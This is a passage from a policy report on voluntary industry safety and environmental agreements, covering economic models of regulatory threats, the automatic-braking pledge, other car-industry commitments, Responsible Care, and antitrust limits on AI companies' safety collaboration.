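The firm and the regulator can also bargain over how much the promise requires. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) studied whether such bargains help or harm the environment. In a related paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), they found that a regulator and a single firm can always reach a deal that benefits both, but that how much pollution the firm agrees to cut depends on how likely legislation is.

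For example, suppose cutting pollution by *z* units costs a firm *z*² dollars, and a law would require 10 units, at a cost of $100. If the law has an even chance of passing, the firm expects to lose $50 by waiting, so it would rather agree to any cut up to about 7 units. The regulator can expect an average cut of 5 units by waiting for the law, so any deal between 5 and 7 units suits them both. If the law has only a 20 percent chance, the range falls to between 2 and about 4.5 units, and the firm won't agree to 5 however skilled the negotiator is.

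Firms may also act without any negotiation, to prevent a campaign for a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that because organising politically takes time and money, an industry can improve its conduct just enough that citizens no longer find it worthwhile to campaign for something stricter. In American data on toxic chemicals, they found that firms cut their releases when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by membership in conservation groups. The measure is imperfect, since members of those groups are also customers and neighbours, who can put pressure on a firm without any law.

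*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) showed that a stronger threat of regulation does not always produce more voluntary action. In its model, an advocacy group sees what the industry has done and then decides whether to campaign for a law. The group compares the cost of campaigning with what a law would add to the voluntary measure, multiplied by the chance of success. The table applies the model to invented numbers and assumes that a campaign costs the group a tenth of what the law would be worth to it.

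| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Voluntary action needed to prevent it (share of what the law requires) | Cost of that action (share of the law's cost) | Expected cost of doing nothing (same measure) | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0% | 0%, since nobody campaigns | Do nothing |
| 15% | 33% | 11% | 15% | Act |
| 50% | 80% | 64% | 50% | Do nothing |
| 90% | 89% | 79% | 90% | Act |

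When a binding rule has a 50 percent chance of passing, the group would accept only a large concession. The industry has an even chance of avoiding any measure at all, so it takes the risk instead of conceding that much. This result depends on the voluntary measure having to become more demanding as the rule becomes more likely. The template letters of the braking pledge had fixed content, which each firm could only accept or refuse. In such cases the simple inequality is a better guide, and a more likely rule does make joining more attractive.

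Lyon and Maxwell also found that when firms do not know how much a campaign would cost its organisers, they sometimes do more than they would if they knew, in case the group can campaign cheaply. This may explain some voluntary action where no rule is expected.

### When one firm can defect

When there are several firms, each has a new reason to stay out of a shared promise. If the others do enough to avert a binding rule, a firm can benefit without contributing. Economists call this free riding.

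In a hypothetical industry of twenty identical firms with the figures above, there is a 30 percent chance of a rule unless at least eighteen firms join the agreement. If all twenty have joined, two can leave, each saving $40 per car, without bringing back the threat of a rule. A third firm would also save $40 per car by leaving, but it would restore the threat, which has an expected cost of $75 per car. It therefore stays, and the agreement holds with two free riders.

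A firm rarely knows whether its departure would be decisive. With these figures, it should stay only if it thinks the chance of being decisive is above 53 percent, because 53 percent of $75 is about $40. If the rule were certain to follow a failed promise, a 16 percent chance would be enough.

The agreement collapses if the regulator has no such line and just becomes a little more likely to act with each defection. A firm with 5 percent of the market that leaves raises the probability of a rule by 1.5 percentage points. That costs it $3.75 per car, far less than the $40 it saves. Every other firm can make the same calculation, so they all leave, and each ends up with an expected loss of $75 instead of a certain cost of $40. A regulator can therefore strengthen a promise without making the rule harsher by announcing in advance how much defection it will tolerate, which NHTSA never did for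 automatic braking.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, analysed free riding under a shared target. Their opening example has two firms that each emit 10 units of pollution without regulation. A firm that emits *e* units earns 100 − (10 − *e*)² dollars. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will tax both firms $4 a unit if they miss that target. If one firm doesn't take part, the other has to cut all 4 units itself to avoid the tax. The table shows the profits, with firm 1's first.

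| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If firm 2 takes part, firm 1 earns $100 by staying out and $96 by joining, so it stays out. If firm 2 stays out, firm 1 does better by making the whole cut alone, which leaves it $84 instead of the $64 it would have after the tax. The stable outcome is that one firm makes the whole cut. The regulator gets its 16 units, but at a higher cost than necessary, since total profits are $184, against $192 before tax if both firms had cut equally.

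The same arithmetic works for twenty such firms. To cut the industry's emissions by 20 percent, they must remove 40 units in total, and a firm does better by taking part than by paying the tax as long as it has to remove no more than 6. Seven firms are therefore enough, and the other thirteen don't have to cut anything. If the target is a 50 percent cut, at least twelve must take part. More demanding targets allow fewer free riders because the participating firms can't make up for as many of them.

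Dawson and Segerson proved that some group of firms large enough to meet the target will always find it worthwhile to do so. They also showed that when no firm would gain by meeting the target alone, it is also stable for no firm to take part. A broker can help firms avoid this outcome by having many of them announce at once. Ten carmakers announced together in September 2015, before the other ten signed.

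Segerson and Miceli were less hopeful about groups of firms, concluding that free riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson's result relies on firms knowing that the regulator is sure to impose the tax if the target is missed, but few real regulators are that predictable.

Unlike the agreement in their model, the braking pledge applied its 95 percent target to each company separately. This also helped the pledge, because Toyota's early progress could not make up for General Motors' delay. A carmaker could free-ride only by refusing to sign or by missing the target under its own name. An industry-wide target, such as AEB on 95 percent of all new American cars, could have been met even if several small companies did nothing. Dawson and Segerson quote a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that found a lot of free riding among small and medium-sized firms when they joined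 agreements through a trade association.

### Signing in one year and paying in another

Joining often costs little at first because the expense comes later, and by then the threat of a rule may have changed. Suppose the firm in the first example signs when the chance of a rule is 30 percent, and a new government then lowers that chance to 10 percent. If the firm has not yet spent the money, keeping the promise would still cost $40 per car but would now avert an expected loss of only $25, so on those figures the firm should break it.

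Breaking a public promise has its own cost, though, in bad publicity and lost trust. Call this *r*. The firm keeps its promise when

*c* − *b* < *p* × *R* + *r*

If *r* is $20 per car, the firm keeps its promise even at 10 percent, since $40 is less than $45. But a firm that breaks its promise loses that $20 only if outsiders can tell. If the promise is too vague to break, or only the firm can check whether it was kept, *r* is close to zero.

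The threat to carmakers weakened in this way in January 2017, when NHTSA refused the petition and a government that wanted fewer rules took office. Yet the share of cars with AEB kept rising. Sensors were getting cheaper, which lowered *c*. IIHS's awards raised *b*, and the annual table of results by company raised *r*. Once a carmaker had designed a system for one model, adding it to the next also cost less. By the time Congress revived the threat in late 2021, most of the companies had reached the target. The pledge therefore didn't need a strong threat throughout, though one may have helped to get companies to sign and to push the slowest ones at the end.

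### Six conditions for a promise that holds

The models suggest six conditions under which competing firms are likely to keep a shared promise. The table compares the braking pledge with these conditions.

| Condition | How it helps | In the braking pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | The firm recovers part of its cost whatever the regulator does | IIHS awards and buyers' interest in crash prevention |
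| Low cost | A weaker threat is enough | Falling sensor prices and an easy braking test |
| Measurable target | Nobody can argue later about what the firm promised | 95 percent of vehicles, with a set cut in speed |
| Outside visibility | Breaking the promise costs the firm its reputation | Yearly figures for each company, but no audit of the factory counts |
| Near-complete membership | Few rivals can undercut those who pay, and a defector stands out | More than 99 percent of the market |
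| Credible threat | Staying out carries an expected cost | A petition in 2016 and an order from Congress in 2021, but little in between |

A promise can hold without meeting all six conditions in full. Private benefit, low cost and a credible threat can substitute for one another because they are all part of the same inequality. Measurability and visibility don't by themselves give a firm a reason to act, but without them neither a regulator nor the public can respond to a broken promise.

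Economists have generally put most weight on the threat of regulation. Lyon and Maxwell quote a 2002 survey by Anna Alberini and Kathleen Segerson, which concluded that voluntary approaches can work well when there is a strong, credible threat and reliable monitoring. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, reviewed the later theory and evidence. She cited several scholars who think voluntary approaches do best under a strong threat, but noted that threats raise problems that ordinary financial incentives do not. The braking pledge fits this view only partly, since many signatories met it early even though the threat was weak. This suggests that private benefit matters more, at least for a feature that customers can see and testers can rate.

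### When a weak promise prevents a better rule

So far the regulator's threat has served to make firms promise something. The same bargain can leave the public worse off, because the promise also removes the chance of the rule. If a rule with a 30 percent chance would bring benefits worth 100, the public can expect 30 from waiting for it. A promise that ends the threat is an improvement only if it delivers more than 30. If the rule had an 80 percent chance, the promise would have to deliver more than 80. The threat that persuades firms to sign therefore also raises the standard that the promise has to meet. (A promise that takes effect years sooner earns some credit for that, which the example leaves out.)

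Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether modest promises weaken the demand for rules. They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, the groups that usually call for environmental regulation. As Malhotra (2019) describes the method, people first said how much they supported a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food. They then read that companies would regulate themselves, and answered again. The companies promised containers with either 70 or 30 percent recycled content, and the promise came from either every company in the industry or half of them.

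The number of companies mattered more than how much they promised. In simulations based on the survey results, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases when companies promised nothing. This fell to 4 percent when the whole industry made a demanding promise, and to 16 percent when it made a weak one. The weak promise thus gave companies about four fifths of the political benefit of the demanding one. Respondents were judging hypothetical policies, and real campaigners have more time to find out what a promise contains. Still, the braking pledge closely resembles the weak industry-wide promise, and NHTSA's 2017 refusal to make a rule may be an example of the effect.

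Near-complete membership therefore makes a promise more likely to hold, but it also makes a weak promise more effective at preventing a binding rule. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the Review of Economic Studies, models how regulators, companies and boycotts interact over time, and finds that letting firms regulate themselves saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

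A regulator can avoid the trade by accepting the promise while continuing to write a stronger rule. But the promise then gives the firms no regulatory relief, so the term *p* × *R* drops out of their calculation. They would still sign if the private benefit exceeded the whole cost. That is more likely when the rule looks certain and the same equipment will count towards it, because the only added cost is then that of acting a few years early. Automatic braking met these conditions fairly well, since NHTSA estimated that the hardware in most cars would also suffice for FMVSS 127. A promise to give up something profitable would be harder to obtain this way.

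### What rivals may lawfully agree on

Dawson and Segerson took their test of a stable agreement from research on cartels. Like a shared safety promise, a cartel needs most of the industry to join, a way for members to check on each other and a reason not to defect. This resemblance is a legal problem. American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. It judges most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

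The braking pledge carried little antitrust risk. It set a minimum that every carmaker could exceed, did not cover prices, and let each company choose its own suppliers and design. Carmakers would have faced much greater risk if they had agreed on what to charge for AEB, or agreed not to offer a better system before a certain date.

Safety promises by AI companies can come closer to violating antitrust law, because some involve holding back a product. According to an article in Lawfare, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such an agreement could reduce a serious danger, but it would also restrict output, as a cartel does, and verifying it could require rivals to see each other's plans.

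Sharing safety information is less drastic but still risky. ProMarket raised two objections to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model to help them secure their software. The first was that about forty large firms were exchanging technical data in private, which might lead them to behave alike in the market. The second was that firms outside the group had to wait for protection their competitors already had, which a court could view as a joint refusal to deal. The second objection is harder to dismiss, although giving everyone a model that is good at hacking would have defeated the project's purpose.

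According to comments by the International Center for Law & Economics, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect attempts to copy their models through mass querying, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, as the American Action Forum notes. They opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Two months later, the acting head of the department's antitrust division warned AI companies against unlawful information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

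Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' caution as a main reason the companies don't cooperate more. The worry is plausible, but it can also give an excuse to a company that would rather not be bound.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, and looks for ways to allow them while keeping the core of competition law. A March 2026 article in Lawfare proposed that Congress protect safety collaboration as it already protects the sharing of cybersecurity information, or that the antitrust agencies say they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. A U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, includes an antitrust exemption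 for cooperation on AI security. It defines unauthorised access to include theft of model weights and copying a model through mass querying. An exemption for sharing information about attacks would not necessarily protect an agreement to delay releasing a model.

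## Other voluntary agreements in the car industry

Carmakers made joint promises long before the braking pledge and have made at least one since. In 2003 most of the companies that later signed the pledge promised to make SUVs and pickups less deadly to people in the cars they hit, and they met their deadline. In 2019 they promised to fit reminders to check the back seat for children. European carmakers promised in 1998 to cut carbon dioxide emissions and missed their target. In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to share pollution-control technology, and the Justice Department later sued them for using the agreement to delay that technology.

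### Crash compatibility, 2003

By 2003 SUVs, pickups and vans made up more than half of new vehicle sales in the United States, up from a fifth in 1980. In a crash, their front ends pushed hardest four to eight inches higher than a car's did. They could therefore ride over the parts of a car that crumple to absorb energy or, in a side crash, hit its occupants in the head.

The head of NHTSA, Jeffrey Runge, preferred voluntary standards but warned carmakers in public and in private that the government would regulate if they did nothing. In the New York Times article *Automakers Agree to Voluntary Rules for S.U.V. Safety*, Hakim (2003) reported that some executives said anonymously that they went along because they saw little choice and would rather get credit for the changes. This is unusually direct evidence that a regulatory threat worked. IIHS organised the talks, and its president, Brian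 O'Neill, said he would pull out if they became "a charade". In *Auto Industry's Voluntary Safety Program for SUVs is a Ploy*, Claybrook (2003) dismissed the plan as a way to avoid real change.

Fifteen companies that together held nearly the whole US market announced the terms that December (The Auto Channel, *Automakers Enhance Occupant Safety With New Voluntary Commitment*, 2003). By September 2009, all their light trucks would have front structures that lined up better with cars, whose bumper zone is 16 to 20 inches above the ground. At least half of a truck's main energy-absorbing structure had to overlap at least half of that zone, or the maker could add a second structure lower down (sometimes called a blocker beam). Anyone could check compliance by putting a truck on a lift and measuring it.

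The companies also promised better head protection in side crashes, mainly through side airbags, in half their vehicles by September 2007 and all of them by September 2009. The final test used IIHS's side crash, with a dummy the size of a small woman in the driver's seat, and limited how violently its head could be shaken.

Each company certified its own vehicles and could exempt any that it judged would lose their practical use if changed to meet the criteria. In August 2009, the trade associations and IIHS told NHTSA that all "applicable vehicles" would comply by the deadline, according to The Auto Channel's *Automakers Achieve Enhanced Safety with Voluntary Commitment's September 1st Milestone* (2009). Some trucks, such as the Ford F-150, had met the height criteria by 2000 and needed no change.

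### Did it save lives?

The best test of the height changes is NHTSA's *Evaluation of the Enhancing Vehicle-to-Vehicle Crash Compatibility Agreement* (Greenwell, 2012). For 57 truck models, Greenwell compared the last three model years before each model met the criteria with the first three after. He counted deaths in the cars the trucks hit, using the same calendar years for both groups so that changes in traffic or in other cars would affect both equally.

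| | Car deaths per million truck-years, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUVs and pickups | 48.7 | 44.8 | −8% |
| SUVs | 37.8 | 31.2 | −17% |
| Pickups | 63.2 | 66.3 | +5% (could be chance) |

The overall drop is statistically significant, but only 34 of the 57 models improved, which could be chance. The difference between SUVs and pickups is also hard to explain, because most of the SUVs had the same kind of frame as a pickup, and those SUVs improved by 18 percent. Greenwell concluded that the agreement had probably helped but that the evidence did not allow an "unequivocal conclusion".

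A 2008 IIHS study had found a larger effect, a 19 percent reduction in deaths among belted car drivers in both head-on and driver-side crashes. But it compared trucks that already met the height criteria with different trucks that did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Greenwell's comparison within each model reduces this problem but misses any gradual improvement.

Over a longer period, SUVs became much less dangerous to people in cars. In 1989–92, car drivers died at a rate 132 percent higher in crashes with SUVs than in crashes with other cars. According to IIHS's *SUVs no longer pose outsize risk to car occupants* (2019), that figure fell to 59 percent in 2009–12 and 28 percent in 2013–16. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) found that even SUVs over 5,000 pounds were 20 percent more deadly than cars in 2017–22, down from 90 percent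 in 2011–16. Pickups were still almost twice as deadly as cars.

IIHS, which helped broker the agreement, gives it much of the credit for the improvement. But cars also became stronger over those years, and fewer SUVs weighed more than 5,000 pounds, so the agreement can't explain all of it. Pickups grew heavier, and the agreement did nothing about weight, since it dealt with the part of the problem that carmakers could fix without selling smaller trucks.

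### A promise and a rule together

NHTSA kept regulating after the carmakers promised to act. In May 2004, five months after the announcement, it proposed a stricter side-impact standard. In August 2005, Congress ordered it to finish one, and it did so in September 2007.

The agreement covered only the driver's head in a crash with a moving barrier. The rule added a crash into a pole at up to 20 mph, with dummies of two sizes, and set limits for the chest, abdomen and pelvis. When NHTSA ran the pole test with the smaller dummy on ten vehicles, seven exceeded at least one limit. In the Volkswagen Jetta, which had earned IIHS's top side-crash rating, the force on the dummy's pelvis was 43 percent above the limit.

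The carmakers' trade association argued that NHTSA had not shown that the smaller dummy would add anything to the voluntary agreement and IIHS's ratings. NHTSA rejected this argument in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Protection in Interior Impact* (2007) and estimated that using the smaller dummy in the pole test would save 78 more lives a year. The industry had tried to use the voluntary agreement to weaken the rule, but because NHTSA was already writing the rule, it could test whether the agreement was enough.

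The promise also made the rule easier to justify. NHTSA wrote that the promise had shown side airbags were feasible across the whole fleet. A full system cost about $243 per vehicle, but the rule would add only $33 on average, because carmakers already planned to install most of the equipment. Even after allowing for those plans, the agency expected the rule to prevent 311 deaths a year. The original deadline for most vehicles was September 2012, but the Federal Register recorded in 2008 that NHTSA had moved it to 2014 for the pole test.

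NHTSA combined a voluntary commitment with a stricter rule for many of the same companies ten years before it accepted the braking pledge in place of a rule.

### Rear-seat reminders, 2019

In 2018, 53 children in the United States died of heatstroke after being left in a vehicle. In September 2019, two trade associations announced that their members would put rear-seat reminders in nearly all new vehicles by the 2025 model year. Those members made 98 percent of the vehicles sold in the country, according to *Carmakers agree to add rear seat reminders to prevent deaths*. Tesla, which belonged to neither association, did not join.

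*Voluntary Agreement Automakers Commit to Helping Combat Child Heatstroke* requires each company to equip at least 95 percent of its annual production, after exclusions, with a system that gives at least a sound and a visual alert after the driver turns the vehicle off. But the agreement sets no performance requirement, as Consumer Reports' *Auto industry agrees to put rear seat reminder systems* pointed out.

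The cheapest way to comply is a door-sequence reminder, such as the one General Motors already sold. If someone opens a rear door before a trip, the car reminds the driver to check the back seat at the end of it. The system can't detect whether a child is there, so it gives the same alert for a bag of shopping, and drivers may learn to ignore it. It also can't help a child who climbs into a parked car. Occupant sensing, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022) lists as another type, counts equally towards the promise. It detects movement in the rear seats and can warn of an actual child.

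At the time, the House of Representatives was considering a bill to require reminders. According to CBS News' *Carmakers to add alerts to prevent child heatstroke deaths*, two Democrats, Frank Pallone and Jan Schakowsky, called the promise a step in the right direction but doubted that voluntary commitments bring real results, and the industry replied that a rule would take four to eight years. A few months later, Chase (2020) told Congress on behalf of safety advocates that such agreements were ineffective, and cited the braking pledge as an example. That example was premature, since half of the twenty companies reached the braking target by that August.

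Congress ordered a rule on rear-seat alerts in the same 2021 act that ordered the AEB rule, and gave NHTSA two years. The agency missed the deadline. The act calls for an alert to check the rear seats but does not require the car to detect a child, so a door-sequence reminder might satisfy the law as well as the carmakers' promise, unless NHTSA decides to require more. Safety advocates want it to do so, because a rule that accepted door-sequence reminders would mostly oblige carmakers to do what they had already promised.

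It is hard to tell whether the companies have kept this promise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2023) counted more than 215 models with a reminder, and its *Automakers* (2024) gave a figure of 263, about five times as many as in 2019. The promise was to make the reminder standard, but the 2023 count includes models on which it was optional. The association also did not give the total number of models. IIHS counted 784 on the American market in 2015, so 263 could be as little as a third, though the two may define a model differently. Even an accurate share of models would not show whether each company had reached 95 percent of its production.

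Deaths fell to 29 in 2023, but the promise probably had little to do with the drop. The yearly number is small and varies a lot, and most cars on the road were too old to have a reminder.

### European carbon dioxide emissions, 1998

The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised the European Commission in 1998 that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than the 1995 average of roughly 186 grams. The Japanese and Korean associations promised the same for 2009. All three also accepted intermediate targets. The Japanese makers' target was 165 to 175 grams in 2003, according to DieselNet's *EU*.

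Public authorities monitored this promise more closely than anyone monitored the braking pledge. Carmakers already had to measure each model's emissions in an official laboratory test, and the Commission published the results every year. By 2003 carmakers had cut emissions by 11.8 percent, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005). That took eight years, and they would have had to cut emissions about 75 percent faster to reach the target in the remaining five.

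| Year | Average for all new cars (g of CO2 per km) |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 172 |
| 2001 | 170 |
| 2002 | 167 |
| 2003 | 166 |
| 2004 | 163 |
| 2005 | 162 |
| 2006 | 161 |
| 2007 | 159 |
| 2008 | 153.5 |

In 2008 the average was 13.5 grams above the target, and carmakers had delivered about 70 percent of the cut they had promised. The yearly figures cover all makers, not just ACEA's members, and the European Commission (2009) warned that they are not fully comparable because the early ones leave out some countries. The gap is too large for these details to matter. The European Commission (2010) concluded that its strategy, whose main part was the carmakers' promise, had "only partly achieved" its aims.

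The target applied to the association as a whole, so a maker of heavy, powerful cars could rely on makers of small ones to meet it, and ACEA had no power over either. More efficient cars saved buyers money on fuel, but many buyers also wanted larger cars, which were profitable to sell. Part of the cut in CO2 came from selling more diesels, which emit less CO2 per kilometre than similar petrol cars but more nitrogen oxides.

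Emissions fell fastest in 2008, while the European Union was preparing a binding law. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by Transport & Environment, a campaign group that favoured the law, credits that year's new fuel-saving models to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes based on CO2. Because all three came at once, nobody can say how much the law contributed. The report also argues that the industry's failure, already clear by 2006, prompted the law.

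The regulation, which the European Union (2009) adopted that April, gave each company its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. Together the targets were meant to bring the average down to 130 grams, with full compliance from 2015. A company that missed its target paid €5 per car for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. A company that sold a million cars and was five grams over owed €235 million.

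The law was less ambitious than the European Union's original plan of 120 grams by 2012. Average emissions reached the promised 140 grams in 2010, two years late, but carmakers met the law's target of 130 grams early, in 2013. These are laboratory figures, and emissions on the road fell by less.

### Pollution-control devices, 1955 to 1969

American carmakers began working together on smog in the 1950s, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution-control devices. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* noted that the government had encouraged them to cooperate. Under the agreement, any useful invention would be available to every company, but there was no target or deadline, and nobody outside the industry checked its progress.

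In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*. It accused them of "hindering and delaying" pollution-control devices since 1953, and alleged that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing the equipment and in buying patents from others.

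Sharing can slow invention because a company that must give its device to its rivals gains no advantage from developing it first. A 1960 California law made this problem worse by requiring devices on new cars only after the state had approved at least two of them. This gave carmakers a reason to make slow progress together, since doing so delayed the requirement.

The government alleged that the carmakers had agreed to hold back exhaust controls in California until the 1967 model year. In 1964 the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, which led the carmakers to fit their own systems to 1966 models. If the allegation was right, they could have acted at least a year sooner than they had said.

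No court decided whether the allegation was right. The companies settled in October 1969 after eight months of negotiation, without admitting guilt or paying a fine. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, a later set of private lawsuits, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. The case helps show how a joint agreement can slow a technology, but it is weaker evidence of how much this one did.

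The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). In 1970 Congress passed a Clean Air Act that required cuts of about 90 percent in the main exhaust pollutants, whether or not a suitable device already existed.

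Joint environmental promises do not always cause this kind of legal trouble. CORDIS's *ACEA commitment in compliance with competition rules* reported that the European Commission examined ACEA's promise under its competition rules and found no problem. ACEA's members had agreed on a result but could still compete over how to reach it.

### The four agreements compared

| | Crash compatibility | Rear-seat reminders | European CO2 | Smog devices |
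|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | People in other cars, and buyers through side airbags | Families with small children | Everyone slightly, and buyers through lower fuel bills | People breathing city air |
| Cost to carmakers | Moderate | Low for door-sequence reminders | High, and rising with each further cut | An extra part that buyers did not ask for |
| Who measures | Companies certify, IIHS tests side protection | The trade association counts models | Public authorities | Nobody |
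| Was a rule near? | Yes, NHTSA threatened one and proposed one within months | A bill in 2019 and an order in 2021, but NHTSA missed its deadline | Not until about 2007 | In California, only once devices were ready |
| Result | Target met on time | Unclear | Target missed | No target, alleged delay |

The threat of a rule explains these results better than private benefit does. The threat was strong and immediate in 2003, and carmakers lowered the front ends of pickups on schedule, even though a pickup's buyer gains nothing from a front end that does less damage to other people's cars. In Europe the threat was remote for most of the ten years, and carmakers missed the fuel economy target even though buyers did gain from better fuel economy. The braking pledge is an exception, since carmakers kept it under a weaker threat.

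Cost also matters, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the threat. Carmakers could meet the 2003 criteria with airbags they were already starting to install and modest changes to the front of a truck, while the CO2 target affected the size and power of everything they sold. Four cases are too few to show how the 2003 agreement would have fared if it had been as expensive as the CO2 target.

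The European promise failed despite good monitoring, but the monitoring made the failure obvious and helped bring about the law. Under the rear-seat promise, each company has its own target, but outsiders can't see which companies have met theirs. The Alliance could fix this by publishing each member's share of production.

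## Voluntary schemes in chemicals, nuclear power and garment factories

A carmaker that leaves automatic braking out of its cars does its rivals little harm, and may even send them customers. But in some industries, one company's accident hurts all the others. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the whole chemical industry lost the public's trust. The share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. A serious accident at one frontier AI company might well affect its rivals in the same way.

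Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the cost of failing to self-regulate often falls on the industry as a whole rather than on individual firms. This gives companies a reason to police each other, but it does not give each company enough reason to be careful. Suppose an accident would cost the firm responsible $300 million and its rivals $1 billion, and the firm could reduce the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points by spending $10 million. The firm would save only $6 million on average, so it would rather not spend the money. Its rivals would save $20 million on average, so they would want to make it spend the money if they could.

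### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Each of its roughly 180 members had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered how to manage safety and pollution but set no targets for cutting pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

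Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. Through the 1990s the association expelled no member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

The best-known test of Responsible Care is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). It uses the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. The data cover 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those firms belonged to the programme, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

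King and Lenox weighted each chemical's emissions by toxicity, based on the smallest spill that companies must report to the authorities. That threshold is one pound for the most dangerous substances and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the former counts 5,000 times as much. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit and measured how far each plant was above or below that level. They averaged the results across a firm's plants to give the firm a score. The change in that score from year to year showed whether the firm was improving faster than similar firms.

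Firms that joined tended to be larger and better known, and they polluted more than others of their size and type. After 1990 they also improved more slowly than non-members, but this result is less certain. It stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, though that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members.

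The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members made faster cuts after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the public's attention to the firms outside it. If so, membership protected firms from public scrutiny, which would also explain why dirtier firms wanted to join.

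There are two reasonable objections to the study. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them appear to pollute more at the start. The study also measured only toxic releases, although the codes covered accidents, transport and dealings with neighbours too. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme replied instead that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to join a security programme with outside verification. These changes were real but came too late to affect the results for the 1990s.

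### More pollution but fewer accidents?

Two economists later found that joining Responsible Care increased plants' pollution but reduced their accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, and found that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. A companion article, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that joining cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 percent.

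The size of the effect on accidents is very uncertain. If a cut of 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year equals 69.3 percent, the rate without the programme would have been about 4.3. When the economists instead matched each member's plant with a similar non-member's, the cut was only 0.66, or about 15 percent of that rate. The larger estimate is valid only if pollution rules pushed some firms into the programme without affecting their accident rates in any other way. If those rules also made managers more careful, the estimate is too high.

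Still, it makes sense that a programme without penalties would do more to prevent accidents than to cut emissions. Companies have their own reason to follow advice on preventing explosions, which destroy their plants and injure their workers, whereas cutting legal emissions mostly benefits people living nearby.

### The move to outside certification

Responsible Care also required companies to be open about their safety policies. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group tested this by telephoning 192 member plants with nine questions. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give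 the information.

In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and companies must renew their certificates every three years. King and Lenox had argued that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credits their research with a direct role in improving the programme.

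Certification seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after certification and found no discernible effect. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010. They also found that members no longer had fewer accidents than comparable firms in those years, either because the programme's benefits came early or because other companies had caught up.

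This is probably because the auditors certify a company's management practices. A company can have all the required procedures and still pollute heavily, since the programme never set a limit on emissions. Outside checks make a promise more reliable only when the promise is clear.

### The 33/50 programme

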